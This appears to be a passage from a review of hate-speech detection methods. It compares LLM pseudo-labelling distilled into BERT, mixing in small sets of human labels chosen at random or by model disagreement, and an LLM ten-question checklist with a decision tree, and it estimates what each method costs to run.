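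Dang and colleagues also found that LLM labels help small models most. They combined the judgements of four LLMs, using a classifier trained on human labels to decide how much to rely on each. Adding these labels to the human ones raised the F1 of a one-billion-parameter Llama from 54.8 to 65.4. Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 76.1 to 76.7, since a model that can already judge the texts about as well as the labelling LLMs has little to learn from their labels.

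### With a few hundred human labels

Shubeli and colleagues next tested how much it helps to add human labels to LLaMA-3's pseudo-labels. They simulated annotation by revealing the benchmarks' existing labels in batches of 200 posts. After each batch, they reset BERT to its source-trained state and fine-tuned it on the pseudo-labels and all the human labels revealed so far. Where a post had both, the human label replaced LLaMA-3's. The table shows mean AUC when they chose the posts at random.

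| Human labels | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.672 | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| LLaMA-3's labels and human labels | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Difference | 0.189 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.008 |

Adding LLaMA-3's pseudo-labels to 200 human labels raises AUC by 0.100, to 0.865. The pseudo-labels alone do nearly as well, since the human labels add only 0.004. Larger sets of human labels help more, and with 2,000 the pseudo-labels are almost unnecessary.

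Human labels help mainly by correcting errors in the teacher model's labels. On HateXplain, LLaMA-3's confident errors were nearly all false positives, so a BERT trained on its labels learns to over-flag in the same way. When an annotator marks a wrongly flagged post as harmless, the training set loses an error and gains a correctly labeled example of the kind of harmless post that LLaMA-3 tends to flag. Labels for posts that LLaMA-3 was unsure about instead add examples that the confidence filter had excluded from training.

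Across all six transfers, 19.1% of randomly chosen human labels replaced a wrong pseudo-label. At that rate, 200 labels correct about 38 errors in a training set that can contain thousands of pseudo-labels, which explains the small initial gain.

Choosing the posts by disagreement between the two models finds more errors. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For BERT's probability $p$, LLaMA-3's score $q$ and their average $m$, it is

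$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p \,\|\, m) + D(q \,\|\, m)\right]$$

where $D(a \,\|\, b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far one probability is from another. If BERT gives a post 0.1 and LLaMA-3 gives it 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. If BERT gives it 0.5, the divergence is only 0.10, so annotators see the first post sooner. With this rule, 27.3% of the human labels replaced a wrong pseudo-label.

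Choosing posts by disagreement hardly changed the final scores, however. With 2,000 labels, mean AUC was 0.906, compared with 0.899 for random choice. Disagreement helped on HatEval but lowered AUC by 0.018 on one of the two transfers to HateXplain. Labeling the posts with LLaMA-3's least certain predictions worked better there. Beating LLaMA-3 on HateXplain took 800 labels with that rule, while random choice took 1,200 on one transfer and 1,600 on the other.

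Across the six transfers, mixed training needed 200 to 800 human labels to outperform the best method without human labels: 200 on Davidson, 400 and 600 on HatEval, and 800 on HateXplain. The Davidson result means little in practice, because distillation alone had already reached 0.966 and 2,000 labels added only 0.005. Some of the gains at these label counts are also no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

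The best figure in the study, a mean AUC of 0.914 with 2,000 labels, is optimistic. For each transfer, Shubeli and colleagues took the combination of pseudo-labelling method and selection rule with the highest AUC on the test set. When several methods are about equally good, their measured scores still differ by chance, so the highest tends to exceed its true value. A platform also couldn't make this choice without its own labelled test set. The best result from a single rule used for every transfer is 0.906, and choosing posts at random gives 0.899. The label-free reference of 0.881 also averages the best score on each transfer, so it is slightly too high as well.

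Mixed training does not outperform the LLM on every dataset. On HatEval's official test set, it never matched LLaMA-3. On ToxiGen, the best mixed version reached 0.868 with 2,000 labels, while LLaMA-3 reached 0.915 with none. With a bad teacher, mixed training can even do worse than training on human labels alone. When the one-billion-parameter OLMo was the teacher, mixed training with 2,000 human labels reached a mean AUC of at most 0.550 on ToxiGen, compared with 0.800 for the same number of human labels alone.

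Adapting a detector to new posts may also make it worse on the old ones. Shubeli and colleagues tested only on the target dataset, but Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested on both source and target in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*. They trained a multilingual BERT on OLID and then adapted it to MLMA, a set of English, French and Arabic tweets. Fine-tuning on up to 500 MLMA tweets alone lowered performance on OLID four to nine times as much as training on both datasets together, and the drop varied a lot between runs. Joint training lowered performance on OLID by 3.2 to 4.1 points and raised it on MLMA by 8.1 to 42.6 points. A platform that still receives posts like those in its source dataset should therefore keep some of them in the training data.

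### Ten questions and a decision tree

The checklist method of Girón and colleagues needs labels from a source dataset but none from the target. The LLM never decides whether a post is hate speech. It answers ten narrower questions, here slightly shortened:

1. Does the text target a person or group because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory or insulting because of that characteristic?
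3. Does it use slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise a group or portray it as a threat?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems, or accuse it of wrongdoing, because of its identity?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it equal rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it directly call on others to attack a group?
9. Does the speaker seriously endorse the message, rather than quote, report or joke?
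10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of their identity?

Each question goes into a separate prompt, with a short explanation of its scope and several worked examples. The answers turn each post into a row of ten ones and zeros. A decision tree, trained on such rows and the source dataset's labels, sorts the post by one answer at a time until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The post's score is the share of training posts in that leaf that annotators labelled as hate. Every leaf must hold at least 1% of the training data, so the tree has at most 100 leaves and is small enough to read.

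One traced comment comes from Measuring Hate Speech. Its writer says that an experience taught them that women "ain't shit". The 24-billion-parameter Mistral answered the questions, and the tree used five of the answers:

| Question | Answer | Model's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Slurs or stereotypes | yes | the phrase is an epithet |
| 9. Endorsement | yes | the writer expresses their own belief |
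| 7. Threat or wish of harm | no | no threat of harm |
| 4. Dehumanisation | yes | the phrase is dehumanising |
| 5. Scapegoating | no | it expresses worthlessness, not blame |

In this leaf, 60% of the training comments were hateful, so the tree labels the comment "hate", which matches the human label. The path also shows where the decision is open to dispute. One worked example in the prompts treats "trash", in a remark about men, as an insult rather than a slur or epithet. By the same standard, "ain't shit" is not an epithet either, although the comment might still count as a negative stereotype. A different answer to question 3 would have sent the comment down another branch. A moderator can find and correct such an answer much more easily than an error in an encoder's 768 numbers.

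The tree did not test whether the comment targets a protected group, although most definitions require this. Across datasets and models, questions 1, 2 and 10 had little influence on the trees. Girón and colleagues suggest these questions are redundant, because a text that dehumanises a group nearly always targets one. But that group need not be protected, and question 4 mentions only "some group".

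The next table compares the checklist with the other methods in the same study. Each figure is the mean AUC across all models and all source datasets other than the test set. The encoder column leaves out DeBERTa's inverted and failed runs.

| Test set | Encoders, fine-tuned | LLMs, prompted directly | LLMs, checklist | LLMs, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.661 | 0.817 | 0.890 | **0.911** |
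| ETHOS | 0.764 | 0.812 | **0.865** | 0.858 |
| Stormfront | 0.775 | 0.790 | 0.843 | **0.846** |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.716 | 0.671 | 0.768 | **0.769** |
| HateXplain | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.742 | **0.812** |

The checklist beats direct prompting on every test set, with the largest gain on HateXplain. It does about as well as fine-tuning the LLM on three of the five test sets. The main exception is the one-billion-parameter Llama, which gained almost nothing from the checklist and got worse on HateXplain and Stormfront. It probably answered the ten questions too unreliably for any tree to help.

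It is unclear how much of the gain comes from splitting the question into a checklist. The direct prompt had no examples or labels, while the checklist had worked examples for every question and a tree trained on thousands of labelled posts. The tree also produced graded scores, which the direct method probably did not. A fairer baseline would give the direct question the same examples and a finely graded score.

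Girón and colleagues emphasise that the checklist keeps more of its in-domain AUC than fine-tuning does, but this is partly because its in-domain AUC is lower to begin with. Which method has the higher absolute AUC on new data depends on the source dataset. With Measuring Hate Speech as the source, fine-tuning did better for all eight LLMs. The checklist did better for five of them with HateXplain and for three with Stormfront. Fine-tuning seems to benefit from a broad training dataset, while the checklist offers some protection when the training dataset is narrow.

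### What each method costs to run

A platform pays to adapt a detector once but pays to classify every post, so the cost of classification usually matters more. Ren and colleagues give the per-post cost of LLMs as a main reason to keep using encoders.

| Method | Work before use | Work for each new post |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, fine-tuned or distilled | short training; for distillation, an LLM labels a few thousand posts | one pass through about 0.1 billion parameters |
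| LLM, fine-tuned | hours to days of training | one pass through 1 to 32 billion parameters |
| LLM, one prompt | none | one pass over the prompt and post |
| LLM, ten averaged prompts | none | ten such passes |
| Checklist | ten LLM answers for every training post | ten written answers |

The studies give few direct measurements of speed. Dang and colleagues used Mistral 7B to label about 240,000 texts, with one prompt per text, in four hours on a single graphics card, or 0.06 seconds per text. Girón and colleagues used a later version of the same model, which took 0.625 seconds per post to answer all ten checklist questions. At these speeds, a million posts would take about 17 hours with the single prompt and a week with the checklist. The two teams used different cards and software, so the comparison is only approximate.

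Larger models make the checklist slower without improving it much. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma took 2.7 seconds per post and had a mean AUC of 0.857 over the five test sets. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma took 0.19 seconds and reached 0.849.

Girón and colleagues argue that running the checklist over the 39,568 comments of Measuring Hate Speech takes about as long as fine-tuning the same LLM on them. This comparison is fair for a team that often has to adapt to new labels, because the team can reuse the answers and retrain only the tree. It is less relevant to a platform with a steady stream of new posts, because the checklist needs ten written answers for each post, whereas a fine-tuned LLM processes the post once and generates no text.

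Neither study timed an encoder, but the difference in computation can be roughly estimated from model size. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so LLaMA-3 8B needs about 73 times as many as BERT for the same text. If a post has 30 tokens and each of ten prompts has 200, LLaMA-3 also processes 67 times as many tokens, so it needs almost 5,000 times as many operations in total. Storing the results for the parts of the prompts that never change would reduce this difference considerably.

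Distillation avoids most of that cost. At the speed Dang and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, running ten prompts on each of 5,000 posts would take about an hour, and BERT would classify everything afterwards. Shubeli and colleagues used longer prompts, which would take more time, but they did not measure time or money. The platform would also have to repeat the process whenever its posts changed enough to make BERT less accurate, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.
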